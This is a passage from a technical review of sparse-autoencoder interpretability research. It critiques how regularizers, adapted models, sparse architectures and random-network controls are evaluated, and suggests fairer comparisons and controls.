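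Judging neurons by what makes them fire may also underrate the baseline. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the contexts might call the neuron polysemantic, but it has the same effect on the output in both. If many baseline neurons are like this, the 35% figure understates how readable the baseline was.

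### SAE losses as a training penalty

The Shakespeare experiment described earlier used SAEs instead of human raters. Its language model had an activation width of 64, with an SAE before the first layer and one after every layer. The combined training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\lambda_i\,\frac{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rec}}_i}{\|X_i\|} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{sparse}}_i\right)$$

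where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary next-character loss, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{rec}}_i$ and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{sparse}}_i$ are the reconstruction and sparsity losses of SAE $i$, $\lambda_i$ is a coefficient, and $\|X_i\|$ is the size of the activations that this SAE reads.

The division by $\|X_i\|$ is meant to stop the activations from shrinking, but it probably doesn't fully remove the incentive to shrink them. If the reconstruction loss is a squared error, multiplying the activations by a factor $a$ multiplies that loss by $a^2$ and $\|X_i\|$ by $a$, so their ratio is still proportional to $a$. A sparsity loss that sums the latents' activations is also proportional to $a$. Dividing the squared error by $\|X_i\|^2$ and the sparsity loss by $\|X_i\|$ would make both terms independent of scale. The reported scores, L0 and the loss gap, don't depend on the scale of the activations,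 though.

A reader asked whether the reason for measuring the gain with fresh SAEs was that SAEs trained together with a model look more interpretable than they are. One of the experimenters replied that the original SAEs were quite good, but that fresh ones were needed to show that the model's own weights had changed. The training penalty was set for an L0 of about 10, while the main comparison used an L0 of about 50, so the gain was not limited to the sparsity used in training.

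The experimenters averaged the results over ten independently trained pairs of models. The regularized model reliably did better on most layers, but on layer 3 it usually did better and sometimes did worse, so the experimenters could have reached either conclusion about that layer if they had trained only one pair. With SAEs inserted at every layer at once, the regularized models again lost less accuracy for the same total number of active latents.

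The SAE gain doesn't seem to come from reduced capability. Both models trained for the same number of steps with the same learning rate, and the regularized one ended with a slightly lower loss. The experimenters suggest that the penalty limited overfitting, which was a problem because the Shakespeare text is short and training went through it several times. Overfitting could also explain the SAE gain, since the baseline may have learned many quirks of individual passages that could be hard for a sparse dictionary to capture. A baseline with dropout or early stopping, which are standard remedies for overfitting, would show how much of the gain comes from reducing overfitting by any means.

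The result before the first layer also deserves less weight than the others, because at that point a GPT-2-style model has only looked up a vector for each character and added one for its position. A better SAE score there means that training found a tidier arrangement of characters and positions, but it isn't evidence about the computation in the layers.

The model had adapted to SAEs much like the fresh ones, so latents might still merge several features. The experimenters' assurance on this point is based on their experience of working with the features, and they report no measurement. They also chose large penalties to make the effect visible and didn't study smaller ones.

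### Adapting a model to a fixed SAE

Training a large model from scratch alongside SAEs is expensive. The fine-tuning method in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* is much cheaper because it freezes a finished model and a finished SAE and trains only the small added weights. If $W_0$ is one of the original weight matrices, the adapted model computes

$$W_0 x + ABx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices whose product has a low rank, between 1 and 256 in these experiments. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. It used 15 million tokens for most of the Gemma experiments, while the original training of Gemma-2-2B used about 2 trillion.

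Adaptation usually closed 30% to 55% of the gap between the spliced loss and the original loss, across SAEs of different widths, sparsities and layers, and across Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It closed a larger share of the gap for sparser and narrower SAEs and for larger models, which may be because those gaps were larger to begin with.

These tests used JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent fires whenever its input exceeds a learned threshold. Changing the layers before such an SAE could change L0, so the experimenters adapted only the layers after it. The SAE received the same activations before and after the adaptation, so its latents fired on the same tokens, its reconstruction error was unchanged, and any description of a latent was as accurate as before. All of the improvement came from later layers processing the same reconstruction differently.

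It's easy to construct a case where this involves no gain in understanding. Suppose the SAE reproduces everything perfectly except one direction $u$ (a vector of length 1), which it reproduces at 80% of its true strength. An adapter can restore the missing part by amplifying that direction:

$$W_0\hat{x} + \tfrac{1}{4}W_0\,u\,(u\cdot\hat{x})$$

If the true strength is $c$, then $u\cdot\hat{x}$ is $0.8c$, and adding a quarter of that restores the missing $0.2c$. A rank-1 adapter can make this correction. If later layers receive the same correction wherever they read this direction, the whole loss gap disappears, even though nobody has learned what $u$ represents or found a better dictionary for it.

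Real SAE errors are more complicated, but the experiments suggest that part of the correction is fairly simple. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave about 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. The adapted layers might also have learned to guess lost information from the latents that remain. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the loss gap.

The experimenters also checked whether the adapted model computed its predictions very differently from the original. Activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than they had been without adaptation, which is evidence that it did not. The improvement was uneven, though, and the loss got worse on 37% of tokens. So for anyone studying the model with an SAE in place, the adapted version is a more accurate stand-in for the original, but adaptation did not make the original activations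 easier to decompose.

Adaptation was most useful with several SAEs at once. With SAEs at seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the spliced loss from 7.83 to 2.78, and with 15 SAEs, from 11.00 to 5.78. Later layers were receiving activations that earlier SAEs had already distorted, so there was much more error for the adapters to correct.

For TopK SAEs, the number of active latents is fixed, so the experimenters could adapt the layers before the SAE as well. That can change which latents fire, and with them the scores that depend on the latents. They ran the SAEBench suite on Gemma-2-2B with one such SAE, before and after adapting the whole model:

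| Score | Before | After | Better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Spurious correlation removal, maximum | 0.448 | 0.526 | higher |
| Spurious correlation removal, average | 0.289 | 0.314 | higher |
| Targeted probe perturbation, maximum | 0.372 | 0.412 | higher |
| Targeted probe perturbation, average | 0.111 | 0.145 | higher |
| Sparse probing, best single latent | 0.732 | 0.760 | higher |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 | higher |
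| Absorption | 0.205 | 0.210 | lower |

Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one class affects only the classifier for that class. Scores on both improved, and single latents identified concepts more accurately, so the latents seem somewhat better at separating concepts. But the descriptions of latents were no more accurate, and absorption didn't improve. These results are for one SAE on one model. Some of the differences are small, and repeated runs have cast doubt on the reliability of many scores in this suite.

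The experimenters also tried steering, which means strengthening a latent's direction to push the model's output towards a topic. They tested latents for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. Steering raised the likelihood of relevant text by 0.4 to 2.5 points more in the adapted model than in the original, on a scale where the original likelihoods ran from 0 to 100. Steering the adapted model had little effect on unrelated text. The adapted model with its SAE was still less capable than the original model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3% without an SAE and 44.2% with one, and adaptation raised the score with an SAE only to 45.8%.

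Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, extended the method by first changing the SAE's dictionary. They penalized overlap between its directions $f_j$, adding

$$\lambda \sum_{j<k} (f_j \cdot f_k)^2$$

to the SAE's reconstruction loss. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma-2-2B, and fine-tuned the model around it on maths problems. The dictionary had 65,536 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so they couldn't all be at right angles, but the penalty could reduce the average overlap.

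They ran the same procedure with four values of $\lambda$, including zero. The run with $\lambda = 0$ is a better control than the original model because it had the same fine-tuning on maths, so that fine-tuning can't explain differences between the runs. Overlap fell steadily as $\lambda$ increased, as expected, because training targeted it. Accuracy on a maths test didn't differ significantly, and interpretability scores stayed similar. A more informative experiment swapped the latents that represent people's names during maths problems. With less overlap, the swap was better at changing the name without disturbing the model's reasoning. This suggests that those particular latents became easier to control. However, the encoder was trained together with the model, so nobody knows whether a new SAE would find the same separation.

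### Sparsity built into the architecture

Some researchers make sparsity part of the model itself, so its own neurons can serve as the units of explanation and no SAE is needed. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, did this with an architecture called CRATE, in which each layer contains something like a small sparse coding procedure. Given an input $Z$ and a dictionary $D$, it starts with all activations $A$ at zero and updates them twice:

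$$A_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_{k-1} - \eta D^{\top}(DA_{k-1} - Z) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

The middle term makes $DA$ a better approximation of $Z$, and subtracting $\eta\lambda$ sets weak activations to zero. Bai and Ma trained models with 1 to 12 layers and compared them with similarly configured GPT-2 models that had the same number of neurons per layer. Their models scored up to 103% higher on automated interpretability.

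This relative figure is hard to interpret without its starting point, since a rise from 5% to 10% is also a doubling. More importantly, CRATE differs from GPT-2 in several ways, including using one attention matrix where GPT-2 uses three and placing the connection that carries information past the MLP differently. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain is due to sparsity. A CRATE model with $\lambda$ set to zero would be a closer baseline.

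In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made a much smaller change. Their model is an ordinary five-layer transformer except that each MLP keeps only its K largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. They trained 35 versions on simple children's stories, with four values of K and a dense version with no limit at each of seven MLP widths. After training, they could choose different baselines for different purposes.

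The main sparse model had 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most eight could be active at a time. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the examples that activated the neuron most strongly, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on each of 20 new examples. The sparse model scored 0.866, where guessing would score 0.5. A dense model with the same loss scored 0.605, so weaker predictions probably don't explain the gap. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, so width alone doesn't explain it either.

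The controls are good, but they don't establish what raises the score. On average, a neuron in the sparse model is active on about one token in a thousand. If it responds to a single word, a description that names the word will separate active from inactive examples almost perfectly. Dividing a broad concept among many narrow neurons could therefore raise the score while leaving more to explain. The sparse model has eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model of equal loss, although far fewer are active at once. Comparing neurons that fire about equally often in the two models would test this explanation.

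Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. It matched the sparse MLP's outputs fairly closely, with a normalized squared error of 0.078, but a typical neuron in it mixed the roles of about 150 neurons in the sparse MLP. Two networks can therefore compute nearly the same thing even though one is much easier to interpret, and a more interpretable model has not necessarily learned less.

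SAE results on the same model were less encouraging. Each MLP output is by construction a sum of at most eight known directions, so an SAE with 8,192 latents and K = 8 could in principle find all of them. The trained SAE had a low normalized error of 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest one in its dictionary was only 0.465 (1 is a perfect match). A transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input rather than from the output itself, reached 0.709. A regularizer could therefore produce cleanly separated units that an SAE fails to find, so SAE scores may not show real gains, in addition to sometimes showing false ones.

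Models that perform equally well may not be equally easy to interpret. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) replaced each MLP with a large pool of neurons and a small network that selects a few of them for each token. At four levels of training compute, with up to 4 billion parameters, the resulting models were competitive with dense and mixture-of-experts models at predicting text. The neurons have no activation function of their own, which should make the models easier to analyze, and adding one made predictions worse.

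For the interpretability study, Schug trained a small four-layer model on children's stories. Tokens with related roles, such as names and pronouns, tended to use similar sets of neurons. For a token like "dog", the most similar sets included some that had been active on other animals, while for "wore" there was no obvious relationship. Ordinary models also have similar activations for related words, so crediting the architecture would require running the same search on a dense model trained on the same stories and finding worse matches.

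### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should test both models with new SAEs, including a design that the regularizer was not built around. For example, if the penalty used SAEs that sum the activations of their latents, they could test with Matryoshka SAEs and transcoders. They should tune each tool separately for the regularized model and the baseline, and use the same amount of SAE training for both models. If a gain appears only with the original design, the regularized model has probably adapted to that design.

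For a model adapted to a fixed SAE, the placement of the new SAEs also matters. If only later layers changed, the activations at the original site would be the same in both models, so a new SAE there couldn't show a difference. It would have to be placed at a later layer, where the activations differ. Even there, an improvement might only show that the model has become more tolerant of errors, so the improvement would need to appear when the new SAE is trained on clean activations.

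The two models should also have the same loss. A good way to arrange this is to train a grid of models, as Korznikov and colleagues did, because the grid provides one baseline with the same loss and another with the same width. Comparing separate skills is also useful, because the SoLU models differed from their baselines on arithmetic and trivia. If the regularizer reduces overfitting or comes with an extra component, another baseline should have the same benefit or component without the regularizer. The model with only a LayerNorm shows how much such a baseline can change the conclusion.

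Human or automated ratings should be blind, cover weak activations as well as strong ones, and account for how often each neuron or latent fires. Otherwise a regularizer can improve the ratings just by moving unclear behaviour outside the sampled range or by making every unit respond to a narrower set of inputs.

Finally, researchers need several independently trained pairs of models. Rating more neurons gives a better estimate for one model, but doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained it again. For instance, Korznikov and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91 for their sparse model, but all 35 of their models used the same random seed. The interval therefore includes variation from the choice of neurons but not variation between training runs.

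A simple sign test gives an idea of how many pairs are enough. If the regularizer had no effect, either model in a pair would be equally likely to score higher. The chance that all $n$ pairs would favour the same side is then

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If the regularizer had no effect, the chance that every pair would differ in the same direction is 25% for three pairs, about 6% for five, 3% for six and 0.2% for ten. Tests that use the size of each difference can work with fewer pairs if the effect is large and consistent, but a single pair can't show how consistent it is.

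## Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

Paired training runs show how much a regularizer changes a score, but not what the score would be if there were no learned structure to find. Without that baseline, a difference between two models is hard to interpret. Researchers have tried to measure it by scoring networks with random weights and dictionaries with random directions. Much of this work concerns the automated interpretability score, which is also the main evidence for several of the sparse architectures described above.

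### How a language model scores a latent

In automated interpretability scoring, researchers run the model and its SAE on a large body of text and record where each latent is active and how strongly. They then show a language model some excerpts that activate one latent, and it writes a short description, such as "words for family members". A scorer, also a language model, uses the description to predict where the latent is active in new excerpts. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's score.

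*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes three versions of the last step, scoring. In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the latent is at each token, and the score is usually the correlation between predicted and true values. Simulation is expensive and needs a capable language model. In detection, the scorer only decides whether the latent is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, the researchers highlight some tokens and the scorer decides whether the latent is active on them.

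In an invented detection test for the description "words for family members", the latent is active in five of ten excerpts. The scorer misses one active excerpt, where the latent fired on "guardian", and wrongly accepts one inactive excerpt, which mentions a "sister company". It classifies the other eight correctly, so the score is 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

If the two groups differ in size, plain accuracy can mislead. A scorer that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time on a set with one active excerpt in ten. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on the two groups:

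$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{4}{5}\right) = 0.8$$

A scorer that always answers "no" gets 0.5 on this measure. Some papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a random active example above a random inactive one. Random guessing also gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Simple latents have an advantage in this scoring. A latent that fired only on the word "sister" would probably score close to 1, although the family latent captures something more general.

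### Scores that don't need the description

A scorer can also be right for reasons unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents. In tests for 500 latents from GPT-2, the active excerpts were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. (The site had not stored the highlighting, so Chen reconstructed it from the site's code.)

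Simulation on such excerpts has a similar weakness. Suppose a test has 20 active excerpts and five inactive ones, as on Neuronpedia, and the latent fires at strength 1 on the middle token of each active excerpt and nowhere else. Predicting 1 for every middle token and 0 for all the others gives a correlation of 0.89 with the true activations. The same rule would do worse on a latent whose activity is spread over several tokens. A regularizer that concentrates activity on single tokens could therefore raise the score obtainable without any description.

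It isn't clear that language models exploit these patterns. In the few stored tests where the position of the highlighting pointed to the wrong answer, the models were usually right. Chen also ran simulation with a commercial decision model called Jev, on the stored excerpts and on new ones cut at random positions. The latents ranked similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but the average score was 0.478 on the stored excerpts and 0.331 on the new ones. The sets also differed in length and in their share of inactive excerpts, so position may not explain the whole drop. The result gives more support for ranking latents within one model than for comparing the average scores of two models.

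A simple control gives each latent the description of a different latent. When Chen did this on the new excerpts, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so nearly all of it depended on the right description. Running this control on both the regularized model and its baseline would show whether a gain comes from the descriptions or from the way the test excerpts were made.

Paulo and Belrose's intruder test doesn't use a description of the latent. The evaluator sees five excerpts, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, people averaged 65%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on each latent correlated with human accuracy at 0.84, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.50 for detection scores. The people were the researchers themselves, so the sample was small and rather expert.

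A badly written description can't lower the score on the intruder test. The test also covers both weak and strong activations, because the four active excerpts come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation. But it probably favours simple latents just as much. If a latent fires only on "sister", that word is highlighted in four of the five excerpts, so the intruder is obvious.

### Networks with random weights

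A high score doesn't show that an SAE has found something learned if the score is just as high for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues popularized this kind of check in 2018 by applying it to saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relies on.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to SAEs. Their first version had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the title of the revision published in 2026 makes a claim about the scores instead. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

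- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance
- the same replacement, except that the token embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for each token) and the matrix that produces the output keep their trained values.

Another control tested a case in which the score should fail. It kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The word "sister" then had a different vector at each occurrence, so no latent could respond to it consistently.

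Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as both explainer and scorer. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The variance explained by the SAE reconstructions for random networks was also much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. Loss recovered is not a useful measure here because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

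The scores may still differ despite the overlap, because a sample of 100 latents can miss a small difference, and Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model. But the differences that regularizers produce can also be small. If a regularized model scores a few hundredths higher than its baseline, and a network that has learned nothing scores about as high as either, the gain is not good evidence that the SAE has recovered more of what the model learned.

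Another test in the same paper suggests that the interpretability score doesn't depend much on how complete the dictionary is. The standard SAE on Pythia-1B had 64 times as many latents as dimensions, with 32 active at a time. An SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions, and four active at a time, had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered but similar interpretability scores. The score is averaged over only the latents an SAE has, so missing features can't lower it.

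*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found the same thing for explained variance, using SAEs trained on the attention and MLP outputs of Pythia-70M instead of the residual stream. The SAEs explained 80% to 90% of the variance in almost every component, and SAEs for the untrained model explained about as much. Yet only the trained model had learned grammar. Removing latents for plural nouns could make it continue a sentence about "the men" with a singular verb.

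They argue that the untrained activations must have inherited regularities from the text, because an SAE with 32 active latents could explain only about 6% of the variance of pure Gaussian noise in 512 dimensions. That limit is too low, because the largest values contribute the most variance. Keeping the 32 coordinates largest in magnitude captures about a third of it, and a big dictionary can do better. The noise control of Heap and colleagues is a safer comparison because it measures what an SAE achieves in practice. SAEs often explained far less of the variance in that control than in the random networks, which supports the same conclusion.

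### What did separate trained from random networks

Heap and colleagues expected random networks to have simpler latents, even where the scores were similar. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. They took the excerpts that activated the latent most strongly and worked out the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The spread is the entropy of these shares:

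$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "sister" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activity equally among "sister", "brother", "mother" and "father" has an entropy of 2.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. For example, one latent in the untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on the token "trainers", whether the text was about shoes, people or medical simulators. A latent in one of the re-randomized networks fired on the token "lat", including in a web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, the word "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. It is easy to see what these latents respond to, but they reveal little beyond which token is present.

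High entropy alone doesn't indicate abstraction, though. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its latents fired on many unrelated tokens, but its interpretability scores were low, so the two measures are more informative together. Heap and colleagues plotted both for individual latents of Pythia-6.9B, which showed a difference that an average over all the latents hides. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a high score, whereas scores in the random networks tended to fall as entropy rose.

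Entropy is still a rough measure. Many language models have separate tokens for "sister", "Sister" and "SISTER", so a latent for that one word can have an entropy above 1. A latent that fires on "bank" only when the text is about rivers has an entropy of 0, although the model must use context to distinguish this meaning from the financial one. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a first attempt and don't claim to measure abstraction directly.

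Two earlier experiments found clear differences between trained and random networks. In one of them, reported in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer, and its latents had higher interpretability scores than those of a random network. Many of the random network's latents responded to single tokens, and the rest made little sense to the researchers. Heap and colleagues regard this as consistent with their own results, since their random networks also did worse when the models were small. If so, a random control run on a small model may overstate how well the score separates trained from random networks in large ones.

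The other experiment, from 2024, used transformers trained on chess games. SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data. In language, a concept often goes with particular uncommon words, so a latent that detects one of those words already seems meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any one move. A network therefore has to compute it, and random weights are unlikely to do that. This suggests testing regularizers on tasks where the important properties can't be detected from single tokens.

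### Dictionaries with random parts

Controls with random networks test whether a score requires a trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues instead tested whether the score requires a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE). They kept the trained model, fixed parts of the SAE at random values, and trained the rest as usual.

In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' decoder directions are random and fixed, but the encoder is trained to determine when each latent is active. The soft-frozen version lets each decoder direction change, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. In the frozen-encoder version, each latent's activation depends on a fixed random direction in the input activations, and training adjusts only the latent's threshold and decoder direction.

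The main results compare the best of the three versions on each test with a fully trained SAE. Interpretability was 0.87 for the best version and 0.90 for the trained SAE. On probing, which measures how well a single latent identifies a labelled concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On editing, which tests whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject without altering others, they were 0.73 and 0.72. Explained variance was 0.79 and 0.85.

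No single version did this well on everything, however. These are averages over three runs for one SAE design (BatchTopK, a variant of TopK) in the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

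Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each score, across two SAE designs and three layers in two models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. The random versions are therefore better described as coming close to the trained SAE than as matching it.

The interpretability score depends only on where a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen versions both have fully trained encoders, so they can learn to fire on describable things even if their decoder directions are poor. Only the frozen-encoder version makes the pattern of firing largely random, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the decoder directions are right, but not that random latents are usually as easy to describe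 as trained ones.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it may seem. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to some feature of the model:

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given feature, but it can learn to point partly towards one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible alignment to about 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. These scores therefore don't depend on the directions being close to the model's features, although they may still benefit from partial alignment.

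Probing has a different weakness. The tester first searches the dictionary for the latent that best separates examples of a concept from other examples, and among tens of thousands of latents, some will fit the concept by chance. A regularizer that leaves fewer latents permanently inactive would give the search more candidates, which could raise the score.

An edit that changes nothing gets an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. In the layer of Llama-3-8B that Korznikov and colleagues tested, one frozen-decoder SAE had an explained variance of 0.000 and identified concepts no better than guessing. Its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Since the trained SAE scored barely above 0.5, a random SAE can come close to its score without being any good.

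### Could the latents of a random network be real?

A high score for a random network can be accurate, because a network that has learned nothing can still carry information about its input. The latent that fired on "trainers" did respond to that token, so a description that names the token would be correct.

Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason. Suppose a vector $x$ is a sum of feature directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, in the amounts listed in a sparse vector $z$. Multiplying $x$ by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

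$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The result is still a sum of directions weighted by the same sparse amounts $z$, but the directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$. An SAE may therefore recover the same features after the multiplication as before it. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions, the sparse structure also survived a random two-layer network.

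*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) shows that transformers can succeed at many tasks when only their embeddings are trained and their other weights are left random. Earlier research had found that untrained convolutional networks, which process images, also extract useful features. So an SAE trained on a random network may be accurately describing information that the network passes along.

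Random networks may also create structure that was not in the text. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data through random two-layer networks, one built from sparse features and the other Gaussian noise. Before the data passed through the network, an SAE could describe the first kind far more sparsely than the second at the same explained variance. Afterwards, it described both with nearly the same sparsity. In that case the sparsity of the output came largely from the network, so a good SAE score wouldn't show that the input had any features. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more in a full-sized random transformer.

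In either case, interpretability scores can correctly show that people can describe the latents without showing that the regularized model is easier to decompose. That claim has to cover what the model learned to do with the text, as well as any structure already in the text that the model could pass along.

### How a regularizer could raise the score

If the simplest latents score highest, a regularizer can raise the average just by increasing their number. Suppose that latents tied to a single token score 0.95 on average and that latents which depend on context score 0.75. If a share $q$ of the latents are of the single-token kind, the average is

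$$0.95\,q + 0.75\,(1 - q)$$

If 40% of latents are single-token in the baseline model and 70% are in the regularized one, the average score rises from 0.83 to 0.89, even though neither the single-token latents nor the context-dependent ones have become easier to describe. If the regularizer also made the context-dependent latents harder to describe, lowering their score to 0.70, the regularized model's average would still be higher than the baseline's, at 0.875.

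Training with a sparsity penalty can push a model to keep less context in the layers where the penalty applies, because an SAE can record which token is present with a single latent but usually needs several more to record the context. Matching the two models' losses limits this, since a model that ignored context would predict badly. But the model could still concentrate its use of context in a few layers, which would improve the scores from the other layers.

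Many of the high-scoring neurons in the sparse transformer described earlier may detect only a single word, and measuring their token entropy would help to show whether they do. Korznikov and colleagues chose the active test excerpts in proportion to activation strength, so strong activations counted for more than weak ones.

A fair comparison would report scores separately for latents of low and high entropy, or compare latents with similar entropy in the two models. A stricter test would first predict each latent's activity from the current token alone, using a table of how often the latent fired on that token in other text. The description would get credit only for improving on the table's predictions. A good description of the "bank" latent would still earn credit, because it can distinguish the river sense from the money sense, which the table can't do. If a regularizer raises the ordinary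 score but not this one, it has probably made the latents simpler without making the model's use of context clearer.

Random networks can also help if they preserve the effects of the regularizer that don't depend on learning. For a change of architecture, such as keeping only the largest activations in each layer, researchers can score untrained models with and without the change. If the model with the change already scores higher, learning can't have caused that part of the gain. For a training penalty, the two untrained models are identical, so researchers would instead have to randomize the weights after training while keeping the mean and variance of each matrix, as Heap and colleagues did. For a weight-sparse model, they should also keep the number of nonzero weights.

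If $S$ is a model's score and $N$ is the score of its random control, the gain beyond the controls is

$$(S_{\text{reg}} - N_{\text{reg}}) - (S_{\text{base}} - N_{\text{base}})$$

For instance, if the regularized model scores 0.89 and its control 0.86, while the baseline scores 0.83 and its control 0.80, both gaps are 0.03 and the result is zero. The same calculation works with frozen SAEs as the controls, but a result of zero could then also occur because the regularizer did separate the model's features and made them easier to find for every SAE, including one with random parts. With either kind of control, scores close to 1 are a problem because they leave little room for the trained model to score higher than its control.

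## Feature splitting and absorption measured on labelled concepts

When a concept is labelled, researchers know beforehand where a latent for it should fire, so they can count the cases it misses without needing a language model's description of the latent. Most of this work uses the first letter of a word, which is easy to label and which a language model has to represent to answer questions about spelling.

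### Splitting

In feature splitting, a small SAE might have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger SAE for the same activations has separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a real example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One SAE with about 16,000 latents had separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase and uppercase L.

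They detect splits with a k-sparse probe, a simple classifier that uses only the k most useful latents. Its F1 score combines precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it detects). If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split. For L, the second latent added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01. For N, no extra latent added as much as 0.01, so N had not split.

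Splitting can reflect a real distinction in the model. The model may treat "l" and "L" differently, and the smaller dictionary had too few latents to show it. An analyst who wants the general concept can then add the two latents together. Splitting is a problem when the model uses the general concept but the dictionary no longer has a latent for it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which only a third of the latents in a doubled dictionary represented new concepts, while the rest represented concepts similar to the old ones, more sparsely.

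Less splitting in a regularized model isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model that had stopped distinguishing "l" from "L" would need only one latent for both.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent remains but fails to fire on some examples of its concept. Bussmann and colleagues found a case in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not fire on "Lily", because a new latent for that name fired instead.

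Suppose a general feature is present on 5% of tokens and a specific feature on 1%, always together with the general one. If each feature has its own latent that fires whenever the feature is present, the two latents add 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 to L0. If the general latent doesn't fire when the specific one does, they add only 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Reconstruction is no worse, because the specific latent's direction can also include the general feature's direction.

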